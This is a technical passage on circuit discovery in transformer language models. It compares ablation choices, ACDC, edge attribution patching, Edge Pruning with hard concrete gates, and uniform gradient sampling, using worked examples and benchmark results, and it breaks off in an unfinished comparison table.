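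Many of those extra parameters would be redundant, because a receiver adds its inputs together and the constants on its closed edges would act as a single free vector. Huang and colleagues begin with one constant per sender, but in a later pruning stage they also train a bias for every receiving vertex. This bias replaces the constants of parts they have already removed and various biases from the model's own layers. Their pruned programs therefore have more freedom to adjust than Li and Janson's circuits.

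A constant can also vary by position. When ablating single components, Li and Janson train a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt and one more for all later positions. For circuits, they use one constant for the whole sequence. Huang and colleagues also use a single constant and describe this as a departure from Li and Janson, although Li and Janson's circuit experiments do the same. Like a shared gate, a shared constant works for inputs of any length. It has less freedom than a mean that varies by position, so the proof doesn't guarantee it a smaller gap, although its divergence was lower in the circuit experiments.

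Li and Janson start each constant at the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. For the shared constant, they average only over positions after the ninth, because early positions may be unusual. They never ablate the padding token at the start. Its value is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information, and heads may attend to it when nothing in the text is relevant.

During pruning, the constants are trained alongside the gates but more slowly, with a learning rate of 0.002 compared with 0.01 to 0.15 for the gates. Each constant is updated only on examples where its gate is fully closed, because the constant that works best when a half-open gate mixes it with the signal may be a poor substitute once the signal is gone.

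Methods that test edges one at a time, such as that of Conmy and colleagues, can't train the constants jointly in this way. The best constants depend on which other edges are missing, so every candidate circuit would need its own training run. To compare search methods fairly, Li and Janson reset the constants to the means after pruning and train them again for 10,000 batches on each finished circuit.

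### Can trained constants repair a circuit?

Unlike zero and mean ablation, optimal ablation fits its replacement constants to bring the pruned model's output closer to the original's. Training favors any constants that do this, so they might make the remaining components do the task in a way the full model doesn't. In that case, optimal ablation would resemble fine-tuning, and the circuit would no longer explain the original model.

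Li and Janson raise this objection themselves and give two replies. First, constants add no new computation because they are the same for every input, so any processing that distinguishes one prompt from another has to come from components the model already has. Their second reply is an experiment with random circuits, which should also do well if constants could produce the behaviour from arbitrary parts.

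| Average divergence (nats) | Mean ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, random circuits | 4.529 | 2.723 |
| IOI, pruned circuit | 0.264 | 0.176 |
| War dates, random circuits | 1.010 | 0.900 |
| War dates, pruned circuit | 0.033 | 0.029 |

The random circuits remained worse than the pruned ones by about 100 standard deviations on IOI and 81 on war dates. To save time, Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 batches in this comparison. They report that, in a smaller check, further training made little difference to random circuits.

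This is good evidence that constants can't build a mechanism out of unrelated parts. But a pruned circuit probably contains most of the right mechanism, and the worry is that constants compensate for the few missing pieces. A more direct test would remove one component known to matter from a good circuit, retrain the constants, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely when the task is complex enough, since spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The IOI results weaken that argument, because Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the name movers are missing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes another form of self-repair, in which some neurons in late MLPs oppose the output of an earlier head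 and do so less when that head is ablated. Self-repair affects every type of ablation, but optimal ablation may be especially prone to it. If one replacement constant triggers the compensation and another doesn't, the first harms performance less, so training will favour it.

Constants can also preserve whatever all the prompts have in common. If a component makes the model more likely to predict a name, and does so equally on every IOI prompt, a constant can have the same effect and the component looks unimportant. The circuit then explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. Mean ablation has the same limitation, which is acceptable as long as the reader knows what the circuit explains.

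*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of fixed circuits with the model's, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. With trained constants, the hand-found IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on nearly all of the model's correct answers but on only 10.0% of its errors. The circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors under mean ablation and 40.6% under counterfactual ablation. The constants were meant to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. But GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 IOI prompts, so a constant that makes the circuit almost always right does very well on average.

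These results fit the idea that constants help a circuit perform the task but make it copy the model less closely, though they aren't conclusive. Under counterfactual ablation, the circuit also chose the wrong name on nearly 9% of the prompts the model got right. Because there are only two names to choose from, any wrong choice on a prompt the model got wrong counts as a match, so some of the 40.6% may be accidental. For circuits from the edge pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, trained constants reproduced slightly more errors than mean ablation (15.2% against 11.4%).

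### Later comparisons of ablations

Benchmark results have been less favourable to optimal ablation than Li and Janson's own. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, circuits found with counterfactual ablation outperformed those found with mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same as each other. However, *MIB* used a version of optimal ablation that needs less compute. It trained the constants beforehand on the task's cross-entropy loss, then used them to rank edges by attribution scores. Li and Janson expect the best constants to depend on which edges are missing, so *MIB* tested a much weaker form of optimal ablation than the one they used for pruning. The results suggest that most of the benefit depends on training the constants and gates together.

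Circuits often fail when a researcher prunes with one ablation and evaluates with another. *Circuit Condensation* replaces removed signals with values from corrupted prompts. In completing a Python function's documentation, two of its circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still had 0.92. Sensitivity to the choice of ablation seems to grow with the share of edges removed, which makes sense because a sparse circuit receives most of its input from substitutes.

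The choice of replacement can also create apparent findings. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values rather than real specialisation.

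For some questions, the choice of substitute matters less than which other components are ablated at the same time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. It scored each ranking of heads by AUC, the probability that a true backup ranks above another head (0.5 is chance). Ablating heads one at a time gave AUCs from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation. A ranking that accounts for the ablation of other heads gave 0.941 to 0.974 across all four substitutes tested. Backup heads do little until the main heads are removed, so a better constant would probably not have revealed them in single-head ablations.

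Huang and colleagues use optimal ablation for everything except products of queries and keys, which they replace with zero. Their programs have to work on inputs of up to 150 tokens, for which matching prompts would be awkward to construct. They also include the replacement constants in the explanation by absorbing them into the program's remaining operations and its final bias. In their program for copying a string without repeated tokens, that bias makes the program stop by favouring the end-of-sequence token when no other token has a strong score. Since constants can affect a pruned model's output in this way, a reader has to take them into account to understand the program.

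## The pruning objective and how it is solved without gates

Once a researcher has settled what can be removed and what replaces it, the remaining choice is which edges to keep. Write C for the set of edges kept, M(X) for the original model's output on a random prompt X, and M_C(X) for its output with every edge outside C ablated. The best circuit is the set C that minimises

E[ KL( M(X) ‖ M_C(X) ) ] + λ · |C|

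where |C| is the number of edges in C. The divergence term rewards faithfulness, and the other term charges λ for every edge. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small have 2^32,491 subsets, a number with 9,781 digits, so nobody can score them all. Nor can a search assume that larger circuits are better, because, as Li and Janson point out, adding an edge can increase the divergence.

### What the divergence compares

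Putting the original model first in the divergence matters most when that model gives several answers substantial probability. Suppose it gives two continuations a probability of 0.49 each, while the pruned model gives them 0.97 and 0.01, with the last 0.02 unchanged. The divergence is 1.57 nats with the original model first and 0.62 with the pruned model first. If the pruned model moved the remaining 0.01 from the second continuation to the first, the divergence would be infinite with the original model first but only 0.68 nats with the pruned model first. In the war-date task, where dozens of years are acceptable, putting the pruned model first would only lightly penalize a circuit that always predicts the same year.

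The usual order also matches the training loss of a language model, which is, up to a constant, the divergence from the true distribution of next tokens to the model's output. The pruning objective has the same form, with the original model's output in place of the true distribution.

Li and Janson give several reasons for using the model's output as the target rather than the correct answers. A model might work out a good answer and then add noise that changes individual predictions but not the average score. A circuit without the noise would count as a complete explanation when measured against labels, even though it fails to predict what the model does. The model's output also provides much more information per prompt about whether a circuit is right, because it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, while a label is a single token.

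They also warn that a circuit can score better on labels than the full model. Some parts of a model may lower its performance on one task but improve it on others, and pruning for correct answers would remove those parts. Conmy and colleagues saw something like this when they pruned for the difference in logits between the two names in IOI. Some small circuits reached a difference of more than 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on their prompts. Pruning for this difference also never recovered the negative name mover heads, which lower the correct name's score. Pruning for low KL divergence did recover them, but only in a much larger circuit of 443 edges, which included several heads that were not in the hand-found circuit.

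### λ as a price

Divergence is measured in nats, so λ is in nats per edge. An edge is worth keeping if removing it from the current circuit would raise the average divergence by more than λ. At λ = 0.05, for instance, an edge is worth keeping if removing it would add 0.06 nats, but not if it would add 0.04.

A sensible value for λ, the penalty per edge, depends on the size of the graph. One of the circuits that Li and Janson found for IOI has 385 edges and a divergence of 0.220 nats. At λ = 0.05, those edges would add a penalty of 19.25 nats, far more than the divergence they could plausibly prevent, so λ has to be much lower for a circuit of this size. There is no correct value, so researchers usually try a range and plot the resulting divergence against the number of edges.

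A constant penalty per edge is the same for a few densely connected vertices as for many sparsely connected ones with the same number of edges. Li and Janson therefore add a further penalty for the vertex at each end of an edge. This penalty is at most λ/2 and is highest when the vertex has few other surviving edges. They expect circuits with fewer vertices to be easier to combine into an account of the whole model, though they note that earlier work gives little guidance on which kind of circuit is easier to understand.

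### A worked example with redundant edges

In an invented example, a model has three edges, A, B and C, and λ is 0.05. A and B are redundant, so removing either one alone increases the loss by 0.02 nats, but removing both increases it by 1.5 nats. C is irrelevant, and removing it adds 0.001 nats whichever other edges are removed.

| Edges kept | Divergence | Price of edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
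| A, B, C | 0 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| A, B | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.101 |
| A, C | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.120 |
| B, C | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.120 |
| A | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| B | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| C | 1.500 | 0.05 | 1.550 |
| none | 1.501 | 0 | 1.501 |

The best circuits keep either A or B and nothing else. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of removing each edge separately from the full model and deletes those with an effect below 0.05. The measurements are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.001, so all three edges are deleted and the total is 1.501, about 21 times the optimum. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because A and B have the same score and any threshold keeps both or deletes both.

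The measurements are correct, but they give the effect of removing A while B is present. The researcher then uses them in a circuit without B, where removing A has an effect of 1.48. The same problem arises with the name mover heads in IOI, whose backups took over when Wang and colleagues removed them.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues avoid this error by measuring each edge in the circuit as it stands after all earlier removals. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works as follows:

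1. Start with the complete graph and choose a threshold τ. Run the model on the matching prompts and store all its signals.
2. Go through the vertices from the output back towards the input.
3. At each vertex, take one incoming edge and replace its signal with the stored one. Run the model and compute the divergence from the original output.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ since the last accepted circuit, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
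5. Continue until no edges are left to test.

The threshold τ has the same role as λ. When τ = λ, each removal subtracts λ from the objective and adds less than λ in divergence, so the objective always falls. But the search is greedy, accepting each improvement as it finds it and never reversing a removal.

With τ = 0.05 and the order A, B, C, the search first removes A, which raises the divergence to 0.02. It keeps B, because removing B as well would raise the divergence to 1.5, and then removes C. The result is B alone, one of the two optimal circuits. If the search starts with B, it ends with A alone.

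The search order can also make the circuit worse. Suppose B works only together with a fourth edge, D, so the model can use either A or the pair B and D. If the search visits A first, it removes A and must then keep both B and D, for a total of 0.121. If it visits B first, it removes B, then D, which no longer does anything, and keeps A, for a total of 0.071. Once ACDC has removed A, it can't restore it to find the better circuit.

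Conmy and colleagues make the order of the incoming edges configurable, normally taking later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. In a small two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, they got better results by taking the heads in each layer in increasing order. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so they could not have known this in advance.

Results on another small model suggest that the greedy search can miss the optimum by a noticeable margin. The model's task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and its graph has 1,377 edges. With a threshold of τ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges and the divergence was 0.33 nats. With τ = 0.095, it kept 34 edges and the divergence was 1.2 nats. If we add a penalty of 0.005 per edge to each divergence, the larger circuit totals 1.62 and the smaller one 1.37. The search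 at the lower threshold therefore found a worse circuit, even under its own penalty, than the search at the higher threshold.

Different runs can also produce different circuits from the same model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, for the task of copying a sequence of tokens. The runs used tokens of different frequencies, with three runs for each condition. The circuits contained different edges even when the token frequency was the same, but edges specific to one frequency band also helped with copying tokens from the others. The paper attributes the different edges to greedy pruning, which has to choose among redundant edges, so small changes in the data can change which ones it keeps.

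It suggests keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This is a reasonable way to find a stable core, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. But this method could fail if three edges were interchangeable and each of three runs kept a different one, because a majority vote would delete all three.

### The cost of testing every edge

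Each test in ACDC requires another forward pass through the model on the whole set of prompts. The tests must run in sequence because each one depends on which edges have already been removed. The published ACDC algorithm tests each edge at most once, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of edges, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes it as growing exponentially with the number of vertices.

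That is still slow. On 50 IOI prompts, with a single input for each head, one run on GPT-2 small took Conmy and colleagues 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. CodeLlama-13B has millions of edges, and every pass would go through a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small. Each new threshold needs a new run.

### Edge attribution patching

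Syed and colleagues replace these separate tests with an estimate from calculus. Let e_clean be the signal on an edge for the original prompt, e_corr the signal for the matching prompt, and L the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits. If L were a straight-line function of the signal, replacing the signal would change L by exactly

(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

This product is the edge's attribution score. It combines how far the signal would move with how sensitive the output is to a small movement in that direction. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k.

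The method needs two forward passes, one for each prompt in a pair, and one backward pass to compute gradients. The number of passes does not depend on the number of edges because each receiving vertex adds its inputs. A small change in any input has the same effect on the sum, so all edges into that vertex share one gradient. In GPT-2 small, one backward pass gives the gradients for all 445 receiving vertices, and multiplying these by the changes in the 157 possible senders gives every edge's score.

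The ranking also provides circuits of every size at once. To choose a size, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) runs a binary search for the smallest k that reaches a target performance. With 32,491 edges, this takes about 15 tests. The search assumes that performance improves as k grows, which isn't guaranteed.

### Where the estimate fails

EAP can't use the KL divergence from the original model as L. That divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpruned model, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead use task-specific measures, which bring back the problems of pruning for correct answers.

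The estimate is also poor if the output responds to a large change differently from a small one. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that the scores correlated weakly with the measured effects of replacing each signal (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. For the edges with the most exaggerated scores, the effect levelled off as the signal moved towards its replacement, so the initial slope overstated the full effect.

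A more serious failure is a score of zero for an edge that matters. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with two heads whose outputs, x and y, are both 1, and an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if both output 0. With both heads active, the value inside the ReLU is −1, and a small change in x or y leaves the result at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero. A gradient-based ranking closely related to EAP found neither head. ACDC found one of them, because the other became essential once it had removed the first.

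Even exact scores would measure each edge separately, so ranking edges by score is safe only if their effects roughly add up. In the three-edge example, keeping the top-ranked edge happens to work because A and B both rank above C. But if we add an edge whose removal always worsens performance by 0.03, that edge ranks first, and a one-edge circuit keeps it and drops both A and B.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

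The integrated-gradients version of EAP addresses the problem of a misleading slope. As the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts, Hanna and colleagues introduced it to make the resulting circuits more faithful. It replaces the single gradient with an average over m points between the original and the corrupted run:

(e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂e at α_k, with α_k = k/m for k = 1, …, m

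The model has its original signals at α = 0 and the corrupted ones at α = 1. Some versions interpolate only the model's input and let the change spread through the layers, while *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* partially applies every replacement. Computing the average takes m forward and m backward passes, plus the runs that supply e_clean and e_corr. The number of passes still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

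In the two-head example, moving x and y together from 1 to 0 leaves the result unchanged for the first half of the path. In the second half, the gradient for each head is 1. Averaging over the whole path gives each head a score of 0.5 in absolute value, and the two scores account for the whole drop from 1 to 0. Averaging also allows the use of KL divergence, whose gradient is generally not zero once the signals have moved away from their original values. The two heads still have equal scores, though, so a threshold can't keep just one.

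### When the cheaper methods are enough

Attribution scores are useful for finding the strongest edges in a large model, comparing many tasks quickly, or narrowing the graph for a slower method. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard most edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This combination matched the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone.

ACDC by itself is practical on small graphs, where it can measure real effects. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Its success depended on the ablation. It recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zero, but did badly when it replaced them with signals from other inputs.

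Early comparisons between these methods are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though it only approximates the kind of measurement ACDC makes. Those circuits were imperfect, so the result was not strong evidence about which method finds the true mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in the more recent *MIB* benchmark, the version of integrated gradients that interpolates the model's input had the best average performance, with other attribution methods competitive. The same paper cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues in which attribution scores varied considerably from input to input. Estimates that take little compute are therefore a serious option in current research and more than a rough first pass, but their stability across samples of prompts is worth checking.

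Training gates takes more compute, but its main advantage is that it decides about all edges together. During training, each edge is present in some trials and absent in others, so the value of A depends on how often B is there to replace it. In the three-edge example, if B is present half the time, removing A raises the loss by an average of 0.75 nats. This is far above the 0.05 penalty for keeping an edge, so training pushes A's gate open. Once B is present at least 98% of the time, removing A raises the loss by less than 0.05, and A's gate can close. Training can therefore keep one of the two edges without anyone choosing the order in which to visit them.

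This made a substantial difference in Li and Janson's 2024 comparison on IOI in GPT-2 small, which took substitutes from matching prompts. Their gated circuit of 385 edges had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar divergence, and 48% lower divergence than the best ACDC circuit of similar size. Gates are no better at identifying redundancy, though. In the two-head transformer, an older gating method that Conmy and colleagues adapted found only one of the two heads, along with several unnecessary parts. A correct solution to the objective would also leave out one head, because a backup adds edges without lowering divergence.

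The other advantage of gates is that researchers can train the optimal ablation constants alongside them, which is impractical with ACDC and EAP. The constants can then adjust as training removes edges, so an edge that would look essential with a fixed substitute may turn out to be dispensable.

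## Training the gates by gradient descent

Gradient descent uses how the loss responds to a small change in each trainable number. A choice between keeping and removing an edge has no gradient because it can't change by a small amount. Letting the gate take any value from 0 to 1 provides a gradient, but the gate may settle at an intermediate value that neither fully keeps nor fully removes the edge.

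Suppose that setting an edge's gate to α raises the divergence by 0.5(1 − α)² nats and adds a penalty of 0.4α. The total is 0.4 if the edge is kept (α = 1) and 0.5 if it is removed (α = 0), so the edge should stay. But at α = 0.6 the total is 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32, lower than either, and training stops there. Li and Janson warn that gates optimised directly tend to get stuck like this, at the best strength for each signal. A penalty on the number of nonzero gates (the L₀ norm) would not reward partial closing, since it would be the same for a gate at 0.1 as for a gate at 1. But that penalty is flat everywhere except at zero, so it has no useful gradient.

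Researchers instead train a probability, θ. Each time the model runs, the edge is present with probability θ and absent otherwise, and training minimises the average total over these random draws. In the example, the average is 0.4θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 − 0.1θ. This is a straight line with its lowest point at θ = 1, so the best solution is no longer a half-open gate.

One way to estimate the slope of that line is to compare the runs in which an edge was present with those in which it was absent. This is correct on average, but Li and Janson got poor estimates from it because most of the variation in the loss came from the random states of all the other edges. The two main solutions are hard concrete gates and uniform gradient sampling. Both sample some gates at intermediate values during training, where the model has a gradient, and use that gradient to push each edge towards being kept or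 removed.

### Hard concrete gates

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, introduced hard concrete gates to remove weights from a network while it trains. They write z for the gate and log α for the number that training adjusts, so α has a different meaning here from the gate α in earlier equations. Each time the model runs, a gate gets its value in three steps:

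1. Sample: draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β). The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch: compute s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ, where γ is slightly below 0 and ζ slightly above 1.
3. Clip: set z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Without the last two steps, a gate could come close to 0 but never reach it. Stretching moves some of the draws below 0 or above 1, and clipping then puts them exactly at 0 or 1. With log α = 0, β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, four draws of u give these results:

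| u | s | s̄ | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The temperature β controls how often a sampled gate is fully open or fully closed. As β approaches zero, nearly every sampled gate is one or the other, but the gradient vanishes.

The sparsity penalty is λ times the probability that the gate is not zero, which has an exact formula:

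P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

With the values above, log(0.1/1.1) is −2.398, and multiplying by −2/3 gives 1.599. The probability that the gate is nonzero is σ(1.599), or about 0.83, so the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of runs. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 in another 17% and partly open in the remaining 66%. If training raises log α to 3, the gate is nonzero 99% of the time and fully open 80% of the time.

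The formula is smooth, so the penalty always has a gradient. The divergence has a gradient only when the sampled gate lies strictly between 0 and 1, because a small change in log α doesn't move a gate that has been clipped to 0 or 1.

After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each gate to σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ, clipped as before. With these settings, the gate is 0 if log α is below −2.4, 1 if it is above 2.4, and a fraction otherwise. A fraction is harmless for their purpose because it only rescales a weight, but pruning for explanation requires rounding it to 0 or 1.

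They also considered the straight-through estimator, a simpler alternative that rounds each gate to 0 or 1 when running the model and ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Every run then uses a real subgraph, but the gradients are biased.

### Edge Pruning

Other researchers had already put hard concrete gates on a model's weights and on the vertices of its graph. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues put them on edges. The list of earlier outputs that edge gates need is called a disentangled residual stream. With it, component i computes

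yᵢ = fᵢ( Σ [ zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ ] )

The sum runs over all earlier components j. The gate on the edge from j to i is zⱼᵢ. The output of j is yⱼ on the original prompt and ỹⱼ on the corrupted prompt. If every gate is 1, the model is the ordinary transformer.

The gates follow the three steps above, with the same stretching interval. However, the formula printed by Bhaskar and colleagues multiplies the noise by 2/3, whereas Louizos and colleagues divide by β. At log α = 0, this would make a gate nonzero 97% of the time instead of 83%, so the released code is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

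#### A target size instead of a fixed price

Edge Pruning has no fixed λ. The researcher sets a target t for the sparsity s, the share of edges removed, and training adds this term to the KL divergence:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Gradient descent adjusts the gates to reduce the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it. If the target sparsity is 0.95 and the current sparsity is 0.90, both multipliers grow, which increases the penalty for keeping edges until the sparsity reaches the target. A researcher can therefore choose the circuit's approximate size in advance, rather than setting the penalty per edge with a fixed λ and finding out the size after training.

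On GPT-2 small, the target sparsity rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The actual sparsity usually ends slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend targets above 1 and use values up to 1.1. No circuit can reach such a target, so the multipliers keep growing while the target is above 1. The circuit's final size presumably depends on the learning rates and the length of the run as well as the target.

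Some gates still have values between 0 and 1 when training ends. Bhaskar and colleagues set the share of edges to keep equal to the average gate value, then use binary search to find the threshold that keeps that share. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Changing the threshold gives a circuit of any size from the same run, although training fitted the gates to only one size.

#### Results on GPT-2 small

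Bhaskar and colleagues published their comparisons in 2024. They tested the circuits on prompts not used for pruning, which earlier work had generally not done. The table gives the divergence and running time for IOI, with 30 sentence templates and a sparsity of 96.6%, or roughly 1,100 edges. All runs used one H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 nats, 5.2 hours | 0.88 nats, 11.3 hours | – |
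| EAP | 3.47 nats, 21 seconds | 3.66 nats, 43 seconds | 3.78 nats, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 nats, 46 minutes | 0.22 nats, 49 minutes | 0.20 nats, 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69 nats, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than chance at this size. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the number of prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. At 32 prompts per step, 3,000 steps cover 96,000 prompts, almost all of the largest dataset, but the extra data helped only modestly.

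On IOI, an Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% sparsity and used 2.65 times fewer edges. The advantage was also clear on war dates, but it was small on gendered pronouns and on a version of IOI with a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that measuring edges one at a time, or estimating their effects from a gradient, may be good enough on such simple tasks.

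#### Recovering known circuits

A low divergence doesn't show that a method has found the right edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues, like Conmy and colleagues, tested their method on two small transformers compiled from known programs. The compiler, Tracr, takes programs written in RASP, the family of languages that includes D-RASP. At each position, one model computes the share of tokens so far that are x. The other model reverses a list. With zero as the substitute, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly.

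ACDC had also recovered its compiled circuits under zero ablation, so this test doesn't separate the two methods. Edge Pruning also needed some tuning on the list-reversing model, where the penalty easily became too weak or too strong until Bhaskar and colleagues lengthened the training to 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for the other model. With an ordinary model, researchers have no known circuit to check such settings against.

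#### CodeLlama-13B

The largest test used an instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions made of True, False, "and", "or" and "not". Bhaskar and colleagues pruned the model once with prompts that gave an instruction and once with prompts that gave three solved examples. Agreement in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave the same answer.

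| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy: instruction | Accuracy: examples | Agreement: instruction | Agreement: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| From instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| From example prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

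Both circuits keep less than 0.04% of the edges and nearly match the full model's accuracy on their own type of prompt. But 90% agreement is less impressive when there are only two possible answers. On the instruction prompts, the model and its circuit would agree about 69% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 edges is strong evidence that the model handles the two kinds of prompt partly in the same way. The shared edges are only part of the mechanism, since they reach 68.25% accuracy on example prompts, compared with 87.25% for the circuit found on those prompts.

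Each of these circuits took about 1,120 GPU-hours to find, and both are still too large to read in full. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted one small part. A head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the operand before it. A head in layer 10 attends from the next operand back to the operator and reads the first head's output there. Together, the two heads may compute the expression's value, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not verify this with interventions.

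### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson developed their method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), at about the same time. Each edge has a trainable parameter θ̃ that can be any number, and θ = σ(θ̃) is the estimated probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. In each run of the model, the edge's gate α gets its value by a random rule that uses w = θ(1 − θ):

- With probability w, α is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.
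- With probability θ − w/2, α is 1.
- With probability 1 − θ − w/2, α is 0.

For θ = 0.7, w is 0.21. The gate is drawn uniformly with probability 0.21, set to 1 with probability 0.595 and set to 0 with probability 0.195. The uniform draw takes equal probability from 0 and 1, so the gate's average value is still 0.7.

#### Why a uniform draw gives the right gradient

Write L(α) for the divergence when one gate has the value α and all the others stay fixed. If α is uniform between 0 and 1, the average slope is

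∫₀¹ L′(α) dα = L(1) − L(0)

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is the divergence with the edge kept minus the divergence with it removed. Training needs the same quantity. If the edge is present with probability θ, the average divergence is θ · L(1) + (1 − θ) · L(0), and its derivative with respect to θ is L(1) − L(0). Slopes at half-open gates therefore give an exact answer to a question about fully open and fully closed ones.

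For example, let L(α) = 0.6(1 − α)³, so that removing the edge adds 0.6 nats. The slope at α = 1 is zero, so a gradient taken in the intact model would miss the edge's effect. The slope at α = 0 is −1.8, three times the true difference of −0.6. At 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the slopes are −1.458, −0.882, −0.450, −0.162 and −0.018. Their average is −0.594, close to the true difference.

Integrated gradients also average slopes along a path, but they move many signals from original to corrupted values together. In UGS, most of the other edges are fully present or fully absent, in random combinations. The average slope therefore estimates how much an edge matters in the kinds of circuit that UGS is sampling at that point in training.

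The argument is exact for one edge at a time, but testing every edge separately would be far too slow. UGS therefore draws many gates uniformly in the same run and assumes that they interfere little with each other. The choice of w limits the interference, because w never exceeds 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as θ approaches 0 or 1. Li and Janson start every θ̃ at 1, which makes θ about 0.73 and w about 0.20. On GPT-2 small, about 6,400 edges are therefore partly open in each run at first, so the assumption is probably weakest early in training.

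They derived this form of w by minimising the expected error of the gradient estimates, under simplifying assumptions. The derivation also suggested sampling edges with noisier gradients more often, but this did not improve the results.

#### One update

Suppose that λ is 0.01, that θ is 0.7, and that an edge's uniform draws in one batch have a mean gradient of −0.03. By this estimate, keeping the edge lowers the divergence by 0.03 nats for a price of 0.01. Ignoring the extra penalty for vertices, the gradient with respect to θ is

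0.01 + (−0.03) = −0.02

Gradient descent moves θ in the direction opposite to the gradient, so θ rises. If the mean gradient had been −0.006, the total would have been +0.004 and θ would have fallen.

Because training adjusts θ̃, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by θ(1 − θ) = 0.21, which gives −0.0042. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent would move θ̃ only from 0.8473 to 0.8477. Li and Janson use Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If the gradient is steady, Adam raises θ̃ by about 0.1, which moves θ from 0.70 to 0.72.

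Each batch contains five different prompts, repeated 12 times with new gate values. After drawing the gates, Li and Janson close every edge that no longer lies on an open route from the model's input to its output, since it can't contribute to the circuit.

#### Comparison with hard concrete gates

| | Hard concrete gates (β = 2/3) | Uniform gradient sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained number | log α | θ̃ |
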